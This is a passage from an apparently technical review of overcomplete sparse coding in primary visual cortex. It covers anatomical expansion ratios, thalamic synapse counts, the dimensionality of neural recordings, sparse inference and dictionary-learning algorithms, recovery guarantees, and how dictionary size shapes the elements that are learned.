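| Leave out inhibitory cells | 3,000 | 30 | 100:1 | Proportion of inhibitory cells estimated from anatomy; their exclusion is an assumption about function |
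| Allow two temporal dimensions per fiber | 3,000 | 60 | 50:1 | Assumed |

The count in the middle step is fairly secure. *A data-informed mean-field approach to mapping of cortical parameter landscapes*, which models this layer, assumes that 75 to 80% of the cells are excitatory, so the ratio after this step is between 100:1 and about 107:1. Recent estimates put the excitatory proportion higher, which would make the ratio about 115:1.

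The last step has no such support, because nobody has measured how many temporal dimensions these cells extract from each fiber. The number two is only an illustration. With three, the ratio would fall to 33:1. If the 30 fibers formed 15 perfect ON–OFF pairs with two temporal dimensions per pair, there would be 30 input dimensions and the ratio would return to 100:1.

The starting ratio matters as much as the corrections. With 10 magnocellular cells per hypercolumn, the better denominator for V1 as a whole, the same two corrections reduce the ratio from 400:1 to 300:1 and then to 150:1. All of these ratios are far above 1, so further corrections could remove most of layer 4Cα's cells from the count and still leave more elements than input dimensions. The mouse has less room for such corrections because its uncorrected expansion ratio is only 6:1 to 24:1.

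### How much of V1's input comes from the thalamus

Excitatory synapses from the LGN are a minority even in layer 4C, where most LGN fibers end. Estimates of their share have risen over the years:

| Estimate | Layer 4Cα | Layer 4Cβ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues (1994) | 1.3–1.9% | 3.7–8.7% | Calculated from earlier data on axons and synapses |
| Latawiec and colleagues (2000) | 8.7% | 6.9% | Synapses counted under the electron microscope |
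| Garcia-Marin and colleagues (2017) | about 15% | about 20% | Three-dimensional electron and confocal microscopy |

*Termination of the Geniculocortical Projection in the Striate Cortex of Macaque Monkey* (Latawiec, Martin and Meskenaite, 2000) reviews the 1994 estimate and also uses the protein parvalbumin to identify the LGN's synapses. The LGN cells that project to layer 4C contain parvalbumin. Some cortical cells do too, but they are inhibitory and their synapses look different. An excitatory synapse with parvalbumin on the sending side therefore almost certainly comes from the LGN.

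They classified 389 synapses from three monkeys. Their percentages imply that only about 27 of these were thalamic, 15 in 4Cα and 12 in 4Cβ. Each share therefore has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between 8.7% and 6.9% could easily be chance. Their result for 4Cα was 185 thalamic synapses per neuron, compared with 40 in the 1994 estimate. That gap is harder to dismiss, and they could not explain it.

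Garcia-Marin, Kelly and Hawken (2017), in *Major Feedforward Thalamic Input Into Layer 4C of Primary Visual Cortex*, found that the thalamic share of excitatory synapses in layer 4C was two to three times as large as the values then in use, and that total densities of synapses and cells were up to 150% of the accepted values. Even so, at least 80% of the excitatory synapses in layer 4C come from sources other than the LGN, mainly other cells in layer 4C and pyramidal cells in layer 6 of V1. Outside layer 4C, the thalamic share can be even smaller. MIT News reports that in layer 2/3 of mouse V1, thalamic inputs make up between 2 and 10% of each cell's excitatory synapses, and anywhere from none to nearly half of those on a single branch of a cell.

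The thalamus could drive V1 strongly even with a small share of the synapses, because synapses differ in strength and timing. If 10% of a cell's synapses were thalamic and each had three times the effect of the others, they would supply 25% of the cell's drive when all its synapses were equally active, and more if the thalamic ones were active together. *How Thalamus Connects to Spiny Stellate Cells in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (da Costa and Martin, 2011) starts from the puzzle that simple cells in the cat respond as if the thalamus completely determined their responses, although it supplies only a few percent of the excitatory synapses in layer 4.

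The cortical synapses may also be passing on a thalamic signal. Imagine a group of identical cells that excite one another. Each receives thalamic input T plus a fraction w of the group's own activity r:

r = T + wr, so r = T/(1 − w)

With w = 0.9, r is ten times T. Each cell gets nine tenths of its excitation from its neighbors, but its activity is still a fixed multiple of the thalamic input. A code with these proportions might therefore carry no information beyond what the LGN supplies.

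The same loop, though, would make V1 activity depend on recent input as well as current input. If a single cell's response would fade over 10 milliseconds after its input stopped, the group's response fades over 10/(1 − w), or 100 milliseconds. This dependence on past input is one way a fiber can supply more than one dimension.

V1 also receives signals that do not originate in the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of corticocortical and thalamocortical top-down inputs in the primary visual cortex*, used light to activate fibers arriving from higher areas of the cortex and thalamus and mapped which V1 cells responded. Their sources included the anterior cingulate cortex, which is not a visual area. The amount of such input varies between layers. In the cat tracer study, higher visual areas contributed only a little to layer 6. But if some V1 cells carry information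 about, for example, what the animal is attending to, we should either remove those cells from the numerator or add the dimensions of attention to the denominator, and either correction lowers the ratio.

Another possibility is that V1 activity represents an inference about the scene. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* (Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli, 2025) models activity in macaque V1 as samples from the probable values of hidden features of the image. On this view, an unchanging image produces different activity patterns over time, and the spread among them reflects how uncertain the interpretation is. Counting neurons might still give the number of features, but the activity at any one moment would be only one sample of their values, whereas in the sparse codes of Olshausen and Field it is the single best set of coefficients for the input.

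### Evidence from recordings

Recordings can test parts of the argument without relying on cell counts. Ringach (2021), in *Sparse thalamocortical convergence*, worked backward from V1 cells to the LGN cells that feed them. A small flickering checkerboard appeared at different places in front of awake mice while a microscope recorded V1 activity, which gave a map of each cell's receptive field. Ringach then assumed that each map is a sum of a smaller set of LGN maps with no negative weights:

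rᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here rᵢ is the map of cortical cell i, hⱼ is the map of LGN input j, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. Non-negative matrix factorization estimates both the LGN maps and the weights from the cortical maps alone. In one group of 101 cells, 18 inputs were enough to reduce the error by 90%. Across all 425 cells in the study, an average of 4.7 inputs supplied 90% of a cell's total weight.

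An earlier experiment on layer 4 cells had estimated 80 thalamic inputs per cell. Both estimates can be right if most inputs are weak. In one of Ringach's examples, a cell has 100 inputs that each contribute 0.1% of the total weight and one that contributes the remaining 90%. The method used in the earlier experiment would give 127 inputs for this cell, which has 101.

The 101 cells and 18 inputs fit the idea that neighboring V1 cells draw on a much smaller shared set of inputs. But their ratio of 5.6:1 is not the overcompleteness of mouse V1, because 101 is just the number of cells recorded in that group. The method may also merge ON and OFF inputs with overlapping fields, and it can miss inputs too weak to make a cell respond on their own.

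Other researchers measure how many dimensions the responses of V1 occupy. If V1 cells only took weighted sums of their input, their responses could not occupy more dimensions than the input effectively does, no matter how many cells there were. Nonlinear responses can, as the three vectors in the plane show. Their least-squares coefficients always add up to zero, so they stay within a plane, just as the inputs do. Minimizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead gives (1, 0, 0) for φ₁, (0, 1, 0) for φ₂ and (0, 0, −1) for φ₁ + φ₂. None of these lists is a weighted sum of the other two, so the responses span three dimensions.

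The inputs can still vary in only two independent ways, so the responses lie on a two-dimensional surface whose folds prevent it from fitting in a plane. The responses have a linear dimension of 3, but their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, is 2.

Rectification can also have this effect. An ON–OFF pair carries one signed number, but because one cell is silent whenever the other fires, plotting their rates against each other gives an L-shape, which spans two dimensions. If the signed number is normally distributed around zero, about 73% of the variance lies along one dimension and 27% along the other. A high linear dimension in V1 is therefore compatible with an overcomplete sparse code, but rectification alone could also produce it.

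The best-known measurement comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), by Stringer and colleagues. They showed natural images to awake mice, recorded from about 10,000 V1 neurons, and split the responses into principal components, which are independent directions of variation ordered from largest to smallest. The variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth had a tenth of the variance of the first. The same pattern appeared when the images were whitened to even out their own variance, so it did not simply come from the statistics of natural images.

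A 1/n curve has no natural cutoff, so the number of dimensions depends on the definition. The experiment used 2,800 images. If the curve held exactly over 2,800 components, the first 1,200 or so would capture 90% of the variance. Another common measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components. It equals k when k components share the variance equally, and for the same curve it is only 44. Both numbers are far below the number of neurons. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) uses the participation ratio and also finds that activity in the visual cortex has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons. The curve is hard to estimate because the responses are noisy and the data sets can have more neurons than trials. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry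 of population responses in the visual cortex* re-examined it with estimators designed for such data.

Linear measures like these also count the extra dimensions that folds and curves create. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, instead estimated the intrinsic dimension of the same mouse data and found it to be about 150. Their method compares the distances between response patterns with those expected in a flat space of a given dimension, using small neighborhoods where a curved surface is nearly flat.

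Smooth responses to the image cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the image signal that drives them. If the estimate is right, at least 150 or so dimensions of the images reached these cells. That is about 67 recorded neurons per dimension, several times the mouse's expansion ratio in cells. We would expect this if many LGN fibers carried overlapping signals. But 2,800 photographs may not cover all the dimensions of a mouse's normal visual input, in which case 67 is too high.

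Much less is known about the macaque, where the anatomical expansion is far larger. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a curve close to 1/n there too, but from only 166 neurons. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compared responses to movies of gratings, natural scenes and noise in two monkeys, with 61 neurons in one and 81 in the other. Responses recorded from 166 neurons cannot span more than 166 linear dimensions, but layer 4Cα has about 4,000 neurons in a single hypercolumn.

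## How an overcomplete sparse code is computed and learned

An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many lists of coefficients for each input. Sparse coding models choose among them using an energy function, which scores each list by how badly it reconstructs the input and how much activity it uses. To encode an image, the model holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the list with the lowest energy. To learn, it adjusts the dictionary to reduce this minimum energy, averaged over many images.

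### The energy function

The model assumes that an image arises in two steps. Each coefficient takes a random value, usually close to zero, and the weighted elements then add up with some noise ε:

x = Φa + ε

The noise in each dimension follows a bell curve with variance σ². Each coefficient independently follows a Laplacian distribution whose average absolute value is b:

P(aᵢ) = (1/2b) exp(−|aᵢ|/b)

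By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list a, given the image, is proportional to the probability of the image given a, times the probability of a itself:

P(a|x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Φa‖²/2σ²) × exp(−Σ|aᵢ|/b)

Here ‖x − Φa‖² is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the dimensions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the energy, apart from a constant:

E(a) = ‖x − Φa‖²/2σ² + (1/b) Σ|aᵢ|

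The list with the lowest energy is therefore the most probable one. Multiplying E by σ² does not move the minimum, so modelers often minimize ½‖x − Φa‖² + λΣ|aᵢ|, where λ = σ²/b. A larger λ reduces activity but increases reconstruction error. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the list that reconstructs x exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values.

A coefficient drawn from a Laplacian distribution is almost never exactly zero. A sparse code has exact zeros because the model keeps only the most probable list of coefficients, and the Laplacian's sharp corner at zero often makes zero the most probable value of a coefficient.

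Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct but is impractical. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) explain in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* that finding the best set of k elements from a general dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and approximations become necessary beyond about 30 variables. The penalty on absolute values avoids this problem because it makes the energy convex, so the energy surface has no separate valleys where a downhill search could get stuck.

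### Finding the coefficients

If the elements all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, each coefficient can be found separately. The first step is to take the dot product β of the element with the input, which is the output of a linear filter. Mairal and colleagues give the rest of the solution, known as soft thresholding:

- If β is greater than λ, the coefficient is β − λ.
- If β is less than −λ, the coefficient is β + λ.
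- Otherwise the coefficient is 0.

With λ = 0.1, dot products of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.05 become coefficients of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.

Elements of an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so their coefficients depend on one another. Iterative thresholding deals with this by repeating three operations, usually starting with every coefficient at zero:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the input to get the residual, r = x − Φa.
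2. Add η(φᵢ · r) to each coefficient, where η is a small step size.
3. Soft-threshold each coefficient, using ηλ as the threshold.

The second operation reduces the error and the third reduces the activity. The procedure converges if η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, the matrix of dot products between elements.

Take three elements of length 1 in a plane, pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and let the input be the 45-degree element itself. The largest eigenvalue is 2, so η can be 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients develop like this:

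| Iteration | 0° element | 45° element | 90° element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.450 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.460 | 0.296 |
| 20 | 0.164 | 0.647 | 0.164 |
| 43 | 0 | 0.885 | 0 |
| Final value | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

All three elements are active at first because they all resemble the input. The middle one matches it best, and as its coefficient grows, less of the input is left for the others to represent. Its coefficient ends at 0.9 rather than 1 because the penalty shrinks every active coefficient.

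The second operation also suggests how a circuit of neurons could do the computation. Written out in full, the dot product of an element with the residual is

φᵢ · r = φᵢ · x − Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ) aⱼ

The first term is feedforward input from the image. Each term in the sum with j ≠ i is a signal from another unit, proportional to that unit's activity and to the overlap between the two elements. The signal is inhibitory when the activity and the overlap are both positive. The term with j = i is a leak that makes the unit's activity decay. Real neurons also have feedforward input, signals from other neurons, a leak and a threshold, but the calculation requires each connection to match the overlap between two elements.

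### Competition between overlapping elements

The central claim of *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* is that this inhibition makes a unit's response depart from the output of its linear filter. Because the elements are not independent of one another, sparse inference recruits only those needed for a given input. The same three elements show the size of the effect. The sparse coefficients below are for a vanishingly small λ, so the reconstruction is exact:

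| Input | Quantity | 0° element | 45° element | 90° element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | Dot product | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45° | Least-squares coefficient | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 45° | Sparse coefficient | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 22.5° | Dot product | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 22.5° | Least-squares coefficient | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 22.5° | Sparse coefficient | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

For the input at 45 degrees, the first element's filter output is 0.71, but its sparse coefficient is 0. For the input at 22.5 degrees, its filter output is 0.92 and its coefficient is 0.54. Least squares also corrects for the overlap between elements, but it does so in the same way for every input, whereas sparse inference changes the correction depending on which elements are active.

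Competition also changes a unit's tuning. As the input rotates from 0 to 45 degrees, the first element's dot product falls slowly, as the cosine of the angle, and would not reach half its peak until 60 degrees. Its sparse coefficient is the cosine minus the sine, which reaches half its peak at about 24 degrees. On the other side, the nearest rival is 90 degrees away, and at −22.5 degrees the sparse coefficient is still 0.92. A unit is therefore more sharply tuned on the side where it has a close neighbor. (These angles are directions in an abstract plane of inputs and do not stand for the tilt of an edge.)

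The effect is stronger when two patterns are present together. Adding the 90-degree element to the 0-degree element leaves the first unit's dot product at 1, because the two patterns are perpendicular. But their sum points at 45 degrees, so the first unit stops responding, as it did when we combined two of the three vectors in the background section. A pattern that has no effect on the unit by itself can therefore suppress the unit's response to another pattern.

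Besides linking such departures to the behavior of simple cells, Olshausen and Field predicted interactions among V1 units responding to natural scenes. Physiologists know many such effects. In surround suppression, a stimulus outside a cell's receptive field reduces the response to one inside it. In end-stopping, the response falls when a bar extends beyond a certain length, and in cross-orientation suppression, a second grating at another orientation weakens the response to the first. Later simulations of a circuit that computes a sparse code reproduced all three, along with the constant width of a cell's orientation tuning as contrast changes. For some effects, the variation across model units also resembled the variation across recorded cells.

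These simulations show that sparse inference can produce the effects, but not that V1 uses it. Contrast gain control can also suppress a cell's response when a second pattern appears. The two mechanisms differ in how they suppress responses. Gain control divides every response by the same pooled activity, so the dot products for the 45-degree input would stay in the ratio 0.71 to 1 to 0.71. Sparse inference silences two units and leaves the third at full strength. A test would need to record cells with overlapping receptive fields at the same time and allow for firing thresholds, which can silence weak responses after division.

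### Learning the dictionary

Signal processing mostly used ready-made dictionaries before Olshausen and Field, whose method learns one from images. For each image, it finds the best coefficients â and then changes the dictionary a little to reduce the remaining error:

Δφᵢ = ε âᵢ (x − Φâ)

Here ε is a small learning rate, not the noise. Each active element moves toward the part of the image that the code failed to reconstruct, in proportion to its coefficient, so inactive elements do not change. The update treats â as fixed but still follows the gradient of the energy, because â is at a minimum, where small changes in the coefficients have no first-order effect on the energy.

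The update also has the unwanted effect of lengthening the elements. In the example with λ = 0.1 and the input at 45 degrees, the final coefficients are (0, 0.9, 0) and the residual is 0.1 times the middle element. The update adds a small multiple of that element to itself, which makes it longer without changing its direction. A longer element can make the same contribution with a smaller coefficient, which reduces the penalty. Doubling the length of every element and halving every coefficient, for example, would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Without a constraint, the elements would grow forever and the penalty would lose its effect. The usual remedy is to rescale each element to length 1 after every update.

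When trained on natural images, this method produces elements that are localized, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. However, recordings in macaques, ferrets and mice have found more varied receptive fields than the early models predicted, including many round ones without a clear orientation. A later version of the algorithm that limits the number of active units, instead of their total activity, does learn small round fields. The mismatch may therefore come from the choice of penalty, so it is not strong evidence against sparse coding in general.

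### Counting all the coefficients that could explain an image

A good dictionary should make the training images probable. The probability of an image includes a contribution from every list of coefficients that could have produced it:

P(x|Φ) = ∫ P(x|Φ, a) P(a) da

Olshausen and Field used only the best list, which accounts for the height of the peak inside this integral but not its width. Lewicki and Sejnowski included the width, which removes the runaway growth.

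To see why, consider a one-dimensional input x and a single element of length c, with very little noise. The best coefficient is x/c. The logarithm of the peak's height contains the term −|x|/(bc), which keeps improving as c grows. But a longer element also makes the reconstruction more sensitive to its coefficient, so the peak gets narrower in proportion to 1/c. The logarithm of the whole integral is

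−|x|/(bc) − log c + constant

This is largest at c = |x|/b. Over many inputs, the best length is the average of |x| divided by b, which makes the coefficients' average size equal to b, the value assumed in the model.

With many elements, the integral has no exact formula, so Lewicki and Sejnowski replaced the peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature:

log P(x|Φ) ≈ −E(â) − ½ log det H + constant

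H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at â. Its determinant is large when the peak is narrow. Using only the best coefficients would keep the term −E(â) but not the determinant, which their method adds.

With an overcomplete dictionary, the reconstruction error has no curvature along combinations of coefficients whose contributions cancel out. The Laplacian penalty has no curvature either, except at its corner, where the second derivative is undefined. Lewicki and Sejnowski addressed this difficulty by replacing the abrupt change of slope at the corner with a smooth tanh function.

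After some simplification, their learning rule becomes

ΔΦ ∝ Φ(sâᵀ/b − I)

where s lists the signs of the coefficients, with zeros for inactive elements, and I is the identity matrix. The −I term shrinks every element and the other term lengthens active ones. For a single element, the two balance when the average size of the coefficient is b, in agreement with the calculation above.

The residual does not appear in this rule, although it drives every update in Olshausen and Field's. At most D coefficients are nonzero, and Lewicki and Sejnowski made the approximation that the active elements form a complete dictionary. When those elements change slightly, the coefficients can adjust to keep the error the same, so the error contributes nothing to the gradient. The simplification also assumes low noise and elements that are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors are in high-dimensional space.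 Near-perpendicularity is doubtful for a heavily overcomplete model of V1, where many elements resemble their neighbors.

Lewicki and Sejnowski reported that the earlier method tends to break down when noise is low or the dictionary is very overcomplete. They tested their own method on artificial two-dimensional data made from three or four known elements. Starting from random vectors, it usually converged in fewer than 20 iterations and found the elements' correct directions in every case, though it estimated their lengths less precisely.

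They also trained a dictionary of 128 elements on segments of speech with 64 samples each. Lewicki and Olshausen explain that such a dictionary can be scored by how many bits its code needs, because a model that better captures the probabilities of the data gives a shorter code. The learned dictionary needed about 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary, which is made of sine waves. Both dictionaries were twice overcomplete, so the gain came from fitting the elements to speech, and the comparison doesn't measure the value of having extra elements. *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, the later journal version, lists other proposed advantages of overcompleteness, including robustness to noise and greater sparseness.

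Other methods approximate the integral, for example by drawing random samples of the coefficients. All of them must account for the coefficients depending on each other once the image is known, because evidence for one element reduces the need for others that could explain the same part of the image. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and it is the same competition as in the three-element example.

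### Overcomplete models without competition

Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003), in *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, avoided this dependence by keeping every response feedforward. Each unit in their model simply computes the dot product uᵢ = wᵢ · x of the image with its filter wᵢ. The responses then determine the probability of the image:

P(x) = exp(−Σ Eᵢ(uᵢ))/Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. In the experiments on images, Eᵢ was γᵢ log(1 + uᵢ²), with a learned weight γᵢ. This energy is lowest when the response is zero and rises more and more slowly for large responses, so the model assigns higher probability to images that produce almost no response in most filters and a strong response in a few.

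With as many filters as image dimensions and no noise, an energy-based model is equivalent to a sparse coding model, which builds an image from independent coefficients. The two differ when there are more filters than dimensions. A sparse coding model allows any combination of coefficients before the image is known, and the coefficients compete to represent the image once it is given. In an energy-based model, the image directly determines every filter's response, but there are many combinations of responses that no image can produce.

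For example, when the elements at 0, 45 and 90 degrees are used as filters, their responses always satisfy u₂ = (u₁ + u₃)/√2. The list (0, 1, 0) therefore cannot be a set of filter responses, even though it is the sparse code for an input at 45 degrees. The energy-based responses to that input are (0.71, 1, 0.71). Teh and colleagues describe a hypothetical and very wasteful way to generate images from their model, in which each response is drawn independently and every list that no image could produce is discarded. They call the resulting dependence among the responses "rejecting away".

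Computing the responses takes a single pass, but learning is difficult because an overcomplete model has no formula for the normalizing constant Z. Teh and colleagues used a shortcut called contrastive divergence. Starting from each real image, the algorithm takes a few random steps toward images with higher probability under the model. It then changes the filters to lower the energy of the real image and raise the energy of the altered one. The shortcut was tested on separating 16 mixed music recordings, using a complete model, for which exact methods exist. Learning from the short random walks separated the recordings as well as learning from samples of the model's true distribution.

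A model with 768 filters, trained on 122,880 natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, learned mostly localized, oriented patterns at several scales. These resemble both the elements that sparse coding learns and the receptive fields of simple cells. We therefore cannot establish that V1 cells compete from the shapes of their receptive fields alone, and would need evidence of the interactions themselves.

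The two models also differ in how sparse their responses are. The energy-based code is sparse in a looser sense, because its filter responses can be small most of the time without being exactly zero. Teh and colleagues emphasize that their energy-based model does not need slow, iterative inference, but they also suggest adding inhibition between units to suppress the less relevant ones. In their preliminary experiments, this inhibition produced good models but brought back the slow optimization for every image.

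A single pass also makes very large models more practical. Osindero (2004), in *Contrastive Topographic Models*, used this approach in models up to 100 times overcomplete. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, combined the two approaches. A feedforward encoder computes an initial code, and the model then searches for a code that is close to it and also reconstructs the image well.

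Teh and colleagues thought models with independent coefficients were better suited to separating sounds, where the sources are independent. Their method cannot recover more sources than there are microphones, but Lewicki and Sejnowski's method found the directions of four sources mixed into two channels. Finding how active each source was at every moment is harder, because many combinations of four activities produce the same two signals.

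### When the original code can be recovered

Suppose that a known dictionary really did generate an input, using only a few elements. Whether the input reveals which ones depends on how similar the elements are. If every element has length 1, the mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. A perpendicular set has μ = 0, and a dictionary with two identical elements has μ = 1. If an exact description uses k elements, and

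k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other description uses as few, and minimizing the sum of absolute values finds it.

The uniqueness part has a short proof. Suppose that two different lists, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, described the same input. Their difference n would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and its elements would cancel out, so Φn = 0. Let nᵢ be the largest entry in absolute value. Taking the dot product of φᵢ with Φn gives

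nᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ · φⱼ) nⱼ

The sum has at most 2k − 1 nonzero terms, and none is larger than μ|nᵢ|. So |nᵢ| is at most (2k − 1)μ|nᵢ|, which requires k to be at least ½(1 + 1/μ). If k is smaller than that, two such lists cannot exist.

The dictionary of 64 single pixels and 64 Walsh functions from the background section has a coherence of 1/8. The limit is therefore ½(1 + 8), or 4.5, so any code with up to four active elements is unique. For the elements at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the coherence is 0.71 and the limit is about 1.2, so only codes with one active element are guaranteed to be unique. The input at 22.5 degrees requires two active elements, and two different pairs describe it exactly. One pair is the elements at 0 and 45 degrees, and the other is the elements at 0 and 90 degrees, with coefficients of 0.92 and 0.38. Minimizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values picks the first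 pair, which would be wrong if the second pair had generated the input.

For V1-like dictionaries, this guarantee is very weak. Two neighboring elements with a dot product of 0.9 reduce the limit to about 1.06 active elements, however well separated the rest are. Even the best arrangement of 1,000 elements in 100 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.095, which limits the guarantee to five active elements. The condition covers the worst case, so recovery often succeeds with more. But the more the elements overlap, the less certain it is that a particular active unit reflects a real cause in the image. Noise adds to the uncertainty because it can make two similar elements fit almost equally well.

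Learning is harder because the dictionary is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer (2015), in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?*, showed that the data can still determine it. Their result requires that no two different lists with at most k active elements produce the same input, which the coherence condition ensures. Given enough suitably varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that describes each one using at most k active elements must then match the original, except that its elements may differ in order, length and sign, with matching changes to the coefficients.

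Such a guarantee can require an enormous number of samples because the number depends on how many combinations of elements are possible. A dictionary of 128 elements has about 10.7 million different sets of four. The theorem also does not guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will find the right dictionary, since the energy is no longer convex when the dictionary and the coefficients can both change. It assumes that an original dictionary exists and that the learner has chosen the correct number of elements. Neither assumption is known to hold for natural images, so two V1 models with different numbers of elements could both reconstruct photographs well with different elements.

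## What changes as a learned dictionary grows

The usual argument for a larger dictionary is that its elements can be more specialized. One element that closely matches a particular structure can replace several of the general-purpose elements that a small dictionary would need to describe it. Experiments on natural images partly support this, but the measured gains are mostly modest and depend on both the images and the rule that chooses the coefficients.

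### Why a larger dictionary could need fewer active elements

Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and that the code describes each one using only the closest element. Coefficients can be negative, so an element also covers the direction opposite to it. With two elements, at 0 and 90 degrees, an input can be up to 45 degrees away from the nearest one. Adding more elements, evenly spaced, narrows the gap:

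| Elements | Overcompleteness ratio | Spacing | Average squared error, relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90° | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 45° | 5.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 22.5° | 1.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 9° | 0.2% |

With 20 elements in the dictionary, one active coefficient does almost as well as two in the complete dictionary. But the first doubling of the dictionary's size reduces error by 13 percentage points, and the second reduces it by less than 4.

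Covering all directions is much harder in a space with many dimensions. If image patches pointed equally often in every direction of a 100-dimensional space, doubling a dictionary of 1,000 elements would reduce the one-element error by only 1 or 2 percent. Real patches point in some directions more often than others, because edges, lines and textures are common. A larger dictionary is useful to the extent that learning can find those directions, so its value has to be measured on real images.

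### From one kind of element to three

In 2009, Olshausen and colleagues varied both the size of the dictionary and the number of active elements. They took about a million patches from 50 natural images and first trained a complete dictionary of 100 elements, one for each effective dimension of a patch. They set the penalty to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels, at which the error has about 8% of the image's variance. Each patch then needed 20 active elements on average.

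These elements resembled Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade toward their edges. Most had an orientation bandwidth near 40 degrees and a spatial-frequency bandwidth near 1.5 octaves, so the highest frequency in an element's range was about 2.8 times the lowest.

The team then trained nine more dictionaries, which were 2.5, 5 or 10 times overcomplete and had 10%, 5% or 1% of their coefficients active. The same percentage corresponds to different numbers of active elements per patch:

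| Size of dictionary | 10% active | 5% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (about 250 elements) | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 times (about 500) | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 times (about 1,000) | 100 | 50 | 10 |

If the percentage of active elements stays the same, a dictionary four times as large uses four times as many of them, although by the flexibility argument it should need fewer. The 10-times dictionary at 1% has 10 active elements, as many as a complete dictionary would have at 10%. To separate the effects of size and sparsity, we should compare dictionaries of different sizes with equal numbers of active elements, such as the two with 25, and dictionaries of the same size with different numbers of active elements.

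Olshausen and colleagues found that increasing either one broke up the single cluster of Gabor-like elements. The change was clearest in the 10-times dictionary at 1%, which had 1,024 elements in three families:

- Ridges are long and thin, with narrow orientation tuning.
- Blobs are round spots of various sizes with no preferred orientation.
- Gratings have repeated parallel stripes and narrow tuning for both orientation and spatial frequency.

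A few elements looked like curved contours, though they could also have been large blobs cut off by the edge of the patch.

If each family specializes in one kind of structure, it should cover the whole patch by itself. The smallest blobs covered it fairly evenly. The ridges left no obvious gaps in position or orientation, and their orientations were more finely spaced near horizontal and vertical, as we would expect from photographs taken with the camera upright. The gratings seemed to cover their range only thinly, but their varying sizes made this hard to judge.

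Olshausen and colleagues suggest that ridges represent edges and contours, while blobs represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines. Competition between elements makes this plausible, because a ridge that fits a long edge well would keep an overlapping blob inactive. The experiment did not test whether blobs are active mainly at corners and line endings.

The nine dictionaries also differed widely in accuracy, from 3.2 to 27 decibels, so the error ranged from about half of the image's variance down to 0.2%. The new families show that the best elements change with dictionary size and sparsity, but comparing how many active elements each dictionary needs would require holding the error fixed.

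### How the penalty changes the effect of size

Varied elements do not require a dictionary as large as this. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, obtained them with one that was only three times overcomplete, by changing the penalty. Their energy function charges a fixed amount for every active unit, however strong its activity:

E(a) = ½‖x − Φa‖² + θ × (number of active units)

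One coefficient of 1 and ten coefficients of 0.1 have the same sum of absolute values, so the usual penalty is the same for both. Rehn and Sommer's penalty is ten times as large for the ten small coefficients. Finding the best set of units is the hard combinatorial problem from the previous section, so their network only approximates the solution. The distribution of shapes among the elements it learned closely matched that of receptive fields in cat and monkey V1.

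Rentzeperis and colleagues compared the two approaches over a wider range of dictionary sizes, using patches from 137 natural images. One model penalized the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Another used a penalty called CEL0, which rises with the size of a coefficient up to a fixed level and then stays flat, so it nearly counts the active units. With about 500 elements, or twice overcomplete, the CEL0 model needed fewer active units when they adjusted both models to leave an error of 21% of the image's variance.

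They then enlarged the dictionaries to about 20 times overcomplete while keeping the number of active units roughly constant. The model with the usual penalty needed about 5,000 elements to match the error that CEL0 reached with 500. The dictionary size a sparse code appears to need may therefore reflect an inefficient way of choosing the coefficients. If V1 chose its active cells better than the usual penalty does, it could reach the same accuracy with a much smaller expansion.

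When Rentzeperis and colleagues ran each coding method with a dictionary that another method had learned, the method's error and activity hardly changed. At that dictionary size, then, the advantage of CEL0 came mainly from how it selected elements rather than from their shapes, so a dictionary can develop more varied elements without noticeably improving the code.

Rentzeperis and colleagues also tested what causes the variety. At equal error, CEL0 learned more varied shapes than the usual model. When they limited the usual model to as few active units as CEL0, its shapes became just as varied, but its error roughly tripled. When they let CEL0 use more units, most of its variety disappeared. The number of active units was a major cause of the variety, though some of the difference may come from the penalties themselves.

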